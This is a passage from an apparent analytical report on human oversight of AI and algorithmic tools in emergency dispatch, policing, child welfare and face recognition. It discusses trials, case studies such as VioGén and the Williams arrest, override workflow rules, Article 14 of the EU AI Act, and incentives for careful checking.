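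Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have given dispatchers more education to improve compliance. But training dispatchers simply to comply would lead to more unnecessary dispatches as well as more recognized cardiac arrests. It would probably be more useful to tell them that about one alert in six is real, that they will usually be right when they disagree with an alert, and that they should still ask one more question before moving on. The alert could also quote the words that triggered it, so that dispatchers have something to check.

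### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

Lee and colleagues searched six databases for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only one randomized trial of AI in dispatch besides the Copenhagen trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran that trial at two Swedish centers between February 2021 and December 2024 and reported it in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026).

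The trial covered situations in which an ambulance became available while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was not. In the other half, it calculated the scores but didn't display them. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

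Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst or tied for worst. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their treatment of missing data could change that. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

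Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, this advice clearly changed what dispatchers did. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores and 54.0% when they couldn't. Some dispatchers also seem to have pressed the button again in the hope of getting advice when none appeared. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons because nobody sent an ambulance before the next comparison, and 200 of these had been assigned to the group without advice.

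The two trials differ in ways that could explain this. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they had to choose someone, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. The Swedish tool also had no false alarms in the usual sense, because one of the patients had to go first and following the advice never required an extra ambulance. Its advice was also right far more often than the Copenhagen alert. Always following it would have produced the correct choice in 72.2% of situations.

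That is better than the 68.3% dispatchers achieved, so on balance their overrides did harm, at least as measured by vital signs. The confidence colors didn't help them choose when to override. They followed red and orange recommendations at nearly the same rate (81.7% and 80.3%), although the red ones were correct in 78.5% of situations and the orange ones in 67.4%. This matches the earlier finding that people often fail to use confidence scores well.

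The dispatchers also acted faster with the advice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the first ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. The advice may have settled disagreements quickly, or dispatchers and nurses may have discussed the patients less. Accuracy also improved, so the faster decisions don't seem to have been worse on average.

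The trial lasted nearly four years, so it is one of the few sources on whether reliance fades. Spangler and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time, but their best estimate was that the odds of following the advice fell by 2% each month (P = 0.07). At that rate, the odds would fall by more than half over the whole trial, so the data don't rule out a substantial loss of reliance.

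### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle uses AI for nearly the opposite purpose, to identify callers who may not need an ambulance right away. Its fire department signed an agreement in 2019 with Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen software, and at first used AI only to review finished calls. Prompts during live calls began in December 2023, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The software listens to every medical call, and when a caller's problem seems minor, a pop-up message suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas.

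American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's ambulance contractor, has run the city's nurse line since 2022. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Ambulances the nurses order are exempt from the city's response-time standards, and the city doesn't track how long they take.

A false alert in Copenhagen could send too much help, but a false prompt in Seattle can leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting for hours. In Seattle, overreliance on prompts is therefore more dangerous than ignoring them, because ignoring a correct prompt usually just sends an ambulance to someone who didn't need one.

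Minor problems are much more common than cardiac arrests, which helps the positive predictive value of the Seattle prompts, but even if most prompts are right, the wrong ones could cause serious harm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 medical callers are suitable for the nurse line, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of the others. Of the 200 resulting prompts, 160 (80%) would be right and 40 would be wrong. The harm would depend on how many of those 40 callers were seriously ill and how often dispatchers caught the mistake, and Seattle hasn't published figures for either.

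In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was 32%. Neither number shows whether the additional referrals were appropriate. The additional callers could all have been people with minor problems whom dispatchers had previously overlooked, or they could have included patients who should have had an ambulance.

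Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers refer callers at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. If every dispatcher had accepted all the prompts, their rates should have moved closer together, so the result is weak evidence against blanket acceptance. It doesn't show that dispatchers checked the prompts well, because some may have accepted nearly all of them while others ignored them.

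### The dispute in Seattle

The department says it has used the technology cautiously. Dispatchers make every decision, and Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that nobody is penalized for ignoring a prompt. The department also has a shortage to manage. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins described a rapidly rising call load and a limited number of units, so each ambulance not sent to a minor problem is available for someone else. Corti says its software supports dispatchers and doesn't override their clinical judgment.

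The critics mostly question the program's disclosure and oversight rather than the use of AI on emergency calls. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was unclear whether the program was good or bad, and that the public needed to know much more. Her colleague Ryan Calo, a law professor, objected that callers didn't know about the AI, and said anyone it helped to misroute has a right to learn how that happened. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the university, questioned why the program hadn't gone through the review that Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires for some technologies.

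Both sides consider the dispatcher's authority important. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates said it matters that dispatchers face no penalty for disagreeing with the AI, because incentives to agree could weaken the human check. Dispatchers also need to find out when they were wrong. If a caller waits six hours for an ambulance that a nurse ordered, the city has no record of the wait, so the dispatcher who accepted the AI's prompt may never hear about it.

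In 2022, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, and was later found dead in her apartment. AMR settled a lawsuit from her estate in the summer of 2026. Her case predates the live prompts, so it is evidence about the nurse line and not about the AI, but it shows what could happen to a patient if a dispatcher accepts a wrong prompt.

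Seattle's city council questioned the fire department in September 2026, and Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). In May, the department had no outcome measures to share. Councilmember Bob Kettle wants the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change.

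In November, a new report made the department's position harder to defend. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a city technology officer had warned the department in a 2019 memo that AI on medical calls could worsen bias, and had recommended safeguards, including telling the public. EMS1 reported that the memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that the department hadn't addressed it before the live prompts began. The Copenhagen software's trouble with language barriers makes the concern about accents credible, though nobody has published error rates for different groups of Seattle callers.

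In response, experts called on the city to suspend the program until it completes a public evaluation. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the university's evaluation had been published or that the department had stopped using the prompts. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a separate transcription pilot for paramedics, not the dispatch prompts.

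The department's case for relieving pressure on ambulances is reasonable, but its evidence doesn't yet show that the prompts do this safely. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. He co-authored the Copenhagen trial, in which alerts for the most serious calls were mostly false and did not significantly improve recognition.

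## Rules for overruling the tool and for second reviewers

Seattle's dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, but that freedom helps little if disagreeing takes much more work than agreeing. Agencies control how much work each option takes through workflow rules, such as how many clicks each choice requires, who must write down reasons, whose approval an override needs, and whether a second person reviews the case.

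### How a rule tilts the choice

Suppose a dispatcher has two options and thinks the software's recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. A wrong decision costs *H* either way, and overriding takes extra effort *k*. Accepting has an expected cost of p·H, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)·H + k. Overriding is the better choice for the dispatcher when:

p > 1/2 + k/(2H)

If overriding takes no extra effort, the dispatcher should override whenever the advice seems more likely wrong than right. If *k* is a fifth of *H*, the dispatcher needs to be 60% sure that the advice is wrong. This threshold depends on how large *k* and *H* feel to the dispatcher. Typing a paragraph is trivial compared with a patient's life, but the dispatcher always notices the typing and may never hear what happened to the patient.

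| Rule | Which choice it makes easier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One click to accept, several steps to override | Accepting | Operators may accept advice they doubt |
| Written reasons for overriding only | Accepting | The agency learns nothing about why operators accept |
| Written reasons for both choices | Neither | Operators may paste in stock phrases |
| Supervisor approval for overriding | Accepting | It takes time, and the supervisor may know less about the case |
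| Overrides in one direction only | Accepting, or overriding in the permitted direction | Errors in the other direction stand |

Asking for reasons only when operators override the tool helps developers find its mistakes, but it also lets operators avoid paperwork by agreeing. Asking for a reason in both cases removes *k* from the formula, because both choices then take the same effort. It may also improve the decision slightly, as writing an explanation did in the large online comparison using reasoning problems. But dispatchers on a busy shift can't write reasons for hundreds of routine acceptances. An agency could ask for a reason on a random tenth of them, or only when the call contains evidence against the recommendation.

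### Spain's one-way override

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers have made more than 7.1 million of these assessments since July 2007, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current protocol. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor and the victim's circumstances, and the software combines the answers into a risk level using a formula that the ministry keeps secret. VioGén is much simpler than the AI in dispatch centers because its formula doesn't learn from new cases, but officers must still choose whether to accept or overrule a score, as dispatch staff do.

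The level affects how much protection the woman gets. Higher levels bring police patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, and extreme cases bring 24-hour surveillance. Women with lower scores mainly get follow-up calls, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

Officers may raise the level at the end of an assessment if they have evidence that the form doesn't capture and think the woman needs more protection, but they may not lower it. The previous protocol, from 2019, had the same rule, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a University of Valencia evaluation of three Spanish prediction tools.

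The rule makes sense if leaving a woman in danger without protection is far worse than protecting one who doesn't need it. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes the kind of case the rule is meant to prevent. In 2020, Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for inadequately protecting a woman who had reported her husband to the Civil Guard. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it one level lower, as *no apreciado* ("not detected"), without making further inquiries.

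The software can also raise a level by itself. In 2019, the ministry added a second scale for the risk of very serious or lethal violence, based on 13 of the form's 35 indicators. If a case scores high on this scale, the software flags it and raises a general score at either of the two lowest levels to medium or high. This protects women whose danger the general score misses, even if an officer doesn't notice it.

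### What the one-way rule leaves open

The rule allows officers to raise a score but does nothing to make it easy. Each level comes with mandatory protective measures, so raising a score creates work. Police must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours and a low-risk case within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court has imposed measures on the aggressor. Raising a woman's score from low to extreme therefore means reassessing her case at least 20 times as often, in addition to the surveillance. In the formula, *k* is largest for the overrides that protect women most.

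This could explain a claim in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers are less willing to question the score when their workload rises. Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, took the claim from earlier research. It couldn't test the claim because the ministry hadn't given it access to the system's data.

The rule also applies only to the final score, but officers control the answers that produce it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires the officer's judgment, such as whether a man is excessively jealous or whether a sexual encounter was forced. An officer who thinks a case is less serious than it sounds can record milder answers and get a lower score without overriding the tool. An agency that wants to prevent unjustified reductions would need to review the answers as well as the overrides.

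Raising scores freely would also have drawbacks, because police have limited staff and every unnecessary patrol is unavailable to someone else. Martínez Garay and colleagues consider the many false positives acceptable for police protection, which hardly restricts the rights of the accused man. They would object if judges automatically used the same levels to justify restraining orders or pretrial detention. VioGén's reports go to judges and prosecutors, so a score that an officer raised as a precaution could become evidence for a much more severe decision.

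### Why a 95% acceptance rate is hard to interpret

Officers kept VioGén's automatic score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study described in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. A decade later, Spanish officials gave about the same figure to The New York Times, whose investigation the AI Incident Database reproduces. Eticas concluded that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents it as an example of automation bias.

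As with Catalonia's prison tool, a low override rate doesn't prove this. Officers who think a score is too high can't change it, so the 95% includes an unknown number of cases in which they disagreed. Officers' judgments also shape the answers on the form, so the score already partly reflects their own view.

Most low scores are also followed by no reported violence, at least for a while. Martínez Garay and colleagues describe a study of 407 cases by researchers connected with the ministry, in which VioGén rated 211 women as having no detected risk. Three of them reported new violence within three months. An officer who raised all 211 scores would have given more protection to those three women and to 208 others who made no new report. The ministry's figures are much higher. Roughly 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% at the next one reported further harm, over periods not specified in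 the investigation.

The most serious failures are cases in which a woman was killed after a VioGén assessment. Current or former partners had killed at least 247 such women by the time of the 2024 investigation. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at one of the two lowest levels. About 90% of the women in the 407-case study were at those levels, so the women who died had probably scored higher than average. But more than half still had a score that usually brings little protection.

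A better test of officers' judgment would be how often they raised the score when they knew something important that the form left out. Workshop participants in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) worried that officers would ignore such information, partly because they might consider the tool more objective than themselves. Outcomes alone can't show whether an officer was right to raise a score. If the extra patrols prevent an attack, the data will record a woman at high risk who suffered no further violence, and the override will look like a mistake.

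### What the 2025 protocol changed

The police began using new software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The new protocol took effect on June 30, 2025. It kept the one-way override but abolished the *no apreciado* level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Interior Ministry explained that the old label seemed to contradict later events in some cases, when women with no detected risk were assaulted, some seriously.

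This changes the wording as much as the calculation. An officer could take the old label to mean that there was nothing to look for, whereas "low" describes a woman's risk relative to that of other victims of gender violence and implies that some risk remains. The earlier experiments on wording suggest that such labels matter, but they can't show whether this one makes officers look harder. The 95% figure predates the new protocol.

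Under the protocol, officers should also compare the victim's account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and police who went to the scene, and leave as few items as possible marked "not known." They can revise the initial assessment for up to 72 hours before sending it to the court. These instructions may improve accuracy more than the override does, because they give officers evidence to check while they can still correct the answers.

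Eticas complained that without clear instructions on when to intervene, women might receive different scores depending on which officer handled their case. The current rule partly addresses this by requiring evidence that the form doesn't capture to overrule the tool, but officers still have to decide how strong that evidence must be.

### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a different kind of barrier. Since 2016, its child-welfare hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. Hotline workers use the score, the caller's account and county records to decide whether to open an investigation. For the highest-risk cases, the default is to investigate, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

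As in Spain, the rule makes it hard to treat a case as less serious than the software suggests. But an investigation is much more intrusive than an extra police patrol, and a needless one can frighten children and lead to a family's separation. Supervisor approval suits these cases better than a ban because it lets workers act on what they know about a family while making a hasty dismissal less likely.

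For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs and display scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores to test whether workers still used their judgment. Workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

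This is some of the best evidence that trained staff can catch a tool's errors in real work. The workers had independent evidence from the caller's account and access to records that the score didn't fully reflect. The fault doesn't show what would have happened without the approval rule, though, and workers might have corrected even more of the errors if overriding had been easier.

Overrides can also change who is affected by the tool's errors. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the county's decisions with what the algorithm alone would have recommended. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 under the algorithm's. This shows that an agency could do harm by making overrides harder without first examining their effects, although the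 smaller gap doesn't prove that individual decisions were more accurate.

### When a second reviewer adds a second check

A supervisor who approves an override is a second reviewer. Some agencies also have a second person review decisions to accept the software's advice. The benefit of a second review depends on whether the second reviewer judges the evidence independently or starts from the first reviewer's answer.

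Suppose a face-recognition system produces 100 false matches and a reviewer mistakenly approves 20 of them. If a second reviewer also misses 20% of false matches, and the two make their mistakes independently, 4 get past both. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the match, and therefore misses 70% of the remaining errors, 14 get past both.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they reject 19%. That may be acceptable before an arrest, when police can usually look for more evidence, but not in an emergency, where rejecting a true alert could leave someone to die.

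Reviewers who work in separate rooms are still not fully independent if they look at the same poor photo, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A second source of evidence, such as a phone record showing where the suspect was, can be more useful than a second reviewer.

Checking everything is also tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These impressions don't show which approach caught the most errors, but they suggest that a second reviewer with a long queue of obvious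 cases may stop reading carefully.

### People who review face-recognition matches

Face-recognition searches usually return a list of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them is a match. This decision is hard because the software selects people who look alike.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how accurately people review candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Untrained participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Australian passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners with extensive training were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. Experience alone doesn't seem to make reviewers more accurate, so an agency should test its reviewers instead of relying on their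 job titles.

Seeing an earlier decision makes the reviewer less independent. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin had more than 300 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs came with an earlier decision of "same" or "different", attributed to a computer or another person. Ratings shifted toward that decision, and a person's decision had about as much influence as a computer's.

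Volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without the labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. So a second reviewer who knows that the first said "match" may study the photos carefully and still approve a false match they would otherwise have rejected. The agency can easily avoid this by hiding the first answer until the second reviewer has decided, and can send disagreements to a third person.

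### How a warning failed to stop an arrest

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times that June, and documents from Williams's lawsuit against the city added detail. Several people reviewed the identification before the arrest, but none added independent evidence that he was the thief.

| Who | What they had | What they did |
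|---|---|---|
| Michigan State Police examiner | A poor-quality still from the shop's video and a list of candidates from the software | Sent Williams's old driver's license photo to Detroit police as a lead, with a warning that it was not a positive identification |
| Detroit detective | The lead and the warning | Put the photo in a lineup with five others |
| Loss-prevention contractor for the shop | The surveillance video; she had not seen the theft in person | Picked Williams from the lineup |
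| Magistrate | A warrant request that presented the lineup as an identification | Approved the arrest |

The examiner correctly and clearly warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective seemed to follow this warning by seeking further confirmation, but the lineup was not an independent check. The software had searched for people who looked like the man in the video, and the contractor then compared the candidate with the same video. If the software had found a convincing lookalike, she was likely to pick him too.

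The lineup also hid the weakness of the evidence from the next reviewer. A magistrate who reads that a witness has identified a suspect will naturally assume that the witness saw the crime. The warning about the software was no longer effective by then, because the case appeared to rest on a witness's identification.

The error became obvious when Williams held the still next to his face during questioning, but he spent about 30 hours in custody. An officer could have compared the two much earlier, or asked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Either step would have tested the match better than the lineup, which mostly repeated it.

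Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting someone identified by face recognition in a lineup. This is better than adding another approval because it specifies what new information the next reviewer must have.

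### How Baltimore County lost a correct decision

In Baltimore County, Maryland, a reviewer caught a mistake by software that searches camera footage for guns, but police still handcuffed a student. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of chips after football practice when the software, made by Omnilert, raised an alert.

Omnilert told the BBC that its review team had verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The first human check therefore repeated the software's error. The district's team then canceled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon, according to a letter to families from the principal, Katie Smith.

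The principal had also received the alert and didn't realize that the safety team had canceled it. She reported the alert to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Allen said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers approached with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him, found no weapon and showed him the picture that had triggered the alert.

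Each person after the safety team acted on less information than the team had. The principal knew about the alert but not about the cancellation. The school officer knew that a principal had reported a possible gun, and the patrol officers knew that a colleague wanted help with a possible gun. The principal's report probably seemed more credible to them than an automated alert would have, although it contained no new evidence.

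Faas and colleagues describe a framework in which an effective overseer needs enough knowledge to recognize a problem, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The safety team had the knowledge and the authority to cancel the alert in the software, but cancelling it didn't stop the response, because someone could still act on the original message outside the software.

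Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, and the superintendent of schools defended the program as one that alerts people so they can take a look. The detection and the district's review did work as intended, but a gun-detection process also includes what happens after the review. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, be at least as conspicuous as the alert, and replace the original image on their screens. The district could also require staff to confirm the alert's current status before calling the police.

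Holding back the alert until the safety team has finished would prevent this error but delay the warning if the gun were real. A compromise is to send the alert immediately, marked "unconfirmed," and follow it with a decision within seconds. The principal could then start moving students away from danger without reporting a confirmed threat.

### Two checks on one ambulance record

Checks can also come at different stages of the software's work. The Seattle Fire Department planned such checks for its transcription pilot, which was due to start in August 2026 and run for at least six months. An app from Corti transcribes the conversation between a patient and an emergency medical technician (EMT) or paramedic, who also takes notes as usual.

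The responder first checks the transcript against their own notes, which the department treats as the source of truth, and corrects any errors in the transcript. A language model then extracts medical details, such as medicines and blood pressure, into a template with links back to the transcript. The responder checks the template and copies the information by hand into the patient's record.

The first check catches transcription errors before the language model uses them. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" in a medicine's dose, the model may put the wrong dose into the template, where it looks like an established fact. Someone who checks only the template against the uncorrected transcript will miss the error because the two match. The second check catches details that the model omits or places in the wrong field. Like police officers who sign AI-drafted reports, the responder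 remains responsible for the final wording.

The department counts the two checks as two "human in the loop" components, but the plan doesn't call for a second person. If the responder misheard the patient and wrote down the wrong medicine, the mistake could get through both checks or even lead the responder to change a correct transcript. According to the department's assessment, the pilot includes no recording, so there may be no audio to check if the notes and the transcript differ.

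Letting the responder's notes override the app makes sense for a diagnosis or a drug the responder gave, but less sense for times. The department expects the app to record the time of a blood pressure measurement more accurately, because responders can't take a measurement and write it down at the same time. If their estimate always overrides the app's time, the record loses one of the pilot's main benefits. It would be better to specify which source takes priority for each type of information.

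Checking twice also takes time, and saving time is one of the pilot's aims. The department said the order of the steps might change slightly and that it would document this during the pilot. The change to watch for is correcting the transcript only after the language model has used it, because the template could then keep errors the responder later fixed in the transcript.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

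Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

Requiring operators to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. Medical research on cognitive forcing suggests that teaching people about a bias doesn't reliably stop them from acting on it. An agency could show every operator a slide about automation bias and still keep a workflow that makes overriding slow and unpleasant. The article's provision on the power to override is more useful, provided that regulators check how much effort an override takes in practice.

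For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from surveillance video, the article also prohibits anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The contractor in the Williams case probably wouldn't have qualified as one of them. "Separately" suggests two independent judgments, but the article doesn't explicitly require hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, or require any evidence beyond the two photos.

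EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person check where it considers the requirement disproportionate, even though these agencies are the most likely to need the check.

It is less clear whether the article covers VioGén. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes the system as likely to be high-risk, because police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Martínez Garay and colleagues think it falls outside the act's definition of AI, because it doesn't learn after deployment. But under that definition an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a formula isn't excluded just because it is fixed. If the article applies, regulators would have to decide whether a ban on lowering scores is compatible with the power to override them.

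Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as police risk assessment and biometric identification. Older systems may have longer, because the act's original text gives public authorities until August 2, 2030 to bring the high-risk systems they already use into compliance.

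## Rewarding careful checking: pay, feedback, test cases and accountability

Workflow rules can require operators to check the AI's advice, but operators also respond to what their employer measures, pays for and punishes, and emergency services mostly measure speed.

### What emergency centers measure now

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) sets a common US target. Its standard requires centers to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95% within 20, according to a local agency's summary, Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The clock stops when the caller and call-taker can talk to each other, so the target doesn't cover the rest of the call.

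The 15-second target still creates pressure to finish quickly, because a call-taker checking an alert can't pick up the next call. Los Angeles police answered about 81% of the 2.9 million 911 calls they received in 2024. The department used the target to calculate how many operators it needs for an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, according to LAPD (2026). At that volume, ten extra seconds on every call would take 55 minutes of staff time an hour, or nearly one more person around the clock. Ten extra seconds on one call in 20 would take less than three minutes.

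Other standards set targets for how quickly centers handle the call itself. NFPA Journal (2023) describes a study of call records from centers that followed a standard, such as the National Fire Protection Association's, and centers that followed none. Centers with a standard processed 65% of calls in under a minute, compared with 27% at centers without one. Better-funded centers may be more likely to adopt a standard, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. Still, targets plausibly make centers faster, which matters a great deal in a cardiac arrest.

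A one-minute target also rewards accepting the software's advice quickly. Suppose the software suggests a category 50 seconds into a call. The call-taker can meet the target by accepting it right away, but not if they ask two more questions first. The center's monthly figures will record the slow call but not the mistake that the questions prevented.

Quality reviews are supposed to balance this. The *NENA/APCO Standard for the Establishment of a QA/QI Program for ECCs* recommends minimum requirements for evaluating how staff process calls. But the phone system times every call, while reviewers examine fewer than 10%, by the estimate given earlier. One inexpensive correction would be to stop counting the time a call-taker spends on a recorded checking question as processing time.

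### Paying for right answers and showing the results

Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards make people check more. In their third experiment, 450 people recruited online solved puzzles with the same kind of sometimes-wrong chatbot as before. A randomly chosen 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

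| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the chatbot when they consulted it and it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle that came without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Most of the designs covered so far reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whereas both fell with the rewards. If the override rates stand in for *c* and *f* in the earlier formula, checking broke even at an advice error rate of about 38% without the rewards and about 16% with them. That is a large improvement, but participants with the rewards still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, even though this cost them money.

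Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Either may have helped. In the maze experiments described earlier, higher pay reduced overreliance without any feedback. Feedback shows people who follow a wrong answer that the chatbot makes mistakes. But participants also improved on the puzzle without a chatbot, which suggests that they tried harder or realized the puzzles were tricky, rather than becoming especially suspicious of the AI.

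For a public agency, feedback is more practical than performance pay. A dispatch center can't easily pay per correct decision, partly because it often never learns which decisions were correct. But it could send call-takers the ambulance crew's findings the day after every call with a cardiac-arrest alert.

The feedback would have to cover all of those calls. If call-takers hear only about calls that led to a complaint or an investigation, they will hear about the correct alert they dismissed but not the dozens of false ones they were right to dismiss. They may conclude that they should accept every alert.

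### What very high stakes change

Puzzle experiments may understate how hard people think when a decision really matters. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. They randomly offered participants a maximum bonus of either $1.30, typical for a laboratory experiment, or $130, more than most of them lived on in a month. Participants also did one task with no bonus.

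The six tasks covered four well-known errors: anchoring, neglecting base rates, failing to test a rule properly, and accepting the tempting answer in bat-and-ball puzzles. Two of the errors each had an abstract task and a more intuitive one.

With the very high bonus, people took about 40% longer, but their accuracy improved significantly on only one of the six tasks, the bat-and-ball puzzles, and only by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with that bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results, and these forecasters expected an improvement of about 25% from the larger bonus.

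One of the base-rate problems closely resembles a dispatcher's task of judging whether an alert is real. Participants were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. They then estimated how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is about 8%, but people usually guess far too high. Offering a month's income for a correct answer didn't fix this, presumably because people who don't know how to combine the numbers can't work it out by concentrating. This supports the earlier suggestion to tell dispatchers how many alerts are real.

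These results also suggest that Shaw and Nave tested incentives under the conditions where they work best. Their experiment used bat-and-ball puzzles, the only task on which Enke and colleagues found that money helped. People can solve these puzzles if they stop and think, so failure often reflects a lack of motivation. The nearest equivalent in emergency work is a check that operators know how to do but tend to skip, such as replaying a few seconds of the call.

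Emergency staff already face higher stakes than any laboratory can create. Reminding them that lives depend on their decisions may slow those decisions without improving them.

### How airports plant test cases

Real errors may be too rare for operators to get much practice at catching them, or for supervisors to learn which operators catch them. A seeded test case puts a known error or fictional threat into the normal flow of work. Airports have the most experience with this method. They use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

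In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 security officers and about 1.2 million inserted images of fictional threats. The software added one to 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected something pressed a button and immediately learned whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the officer looked at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff searched the bag.

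These scores partly reflect real ability. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests, and officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it.

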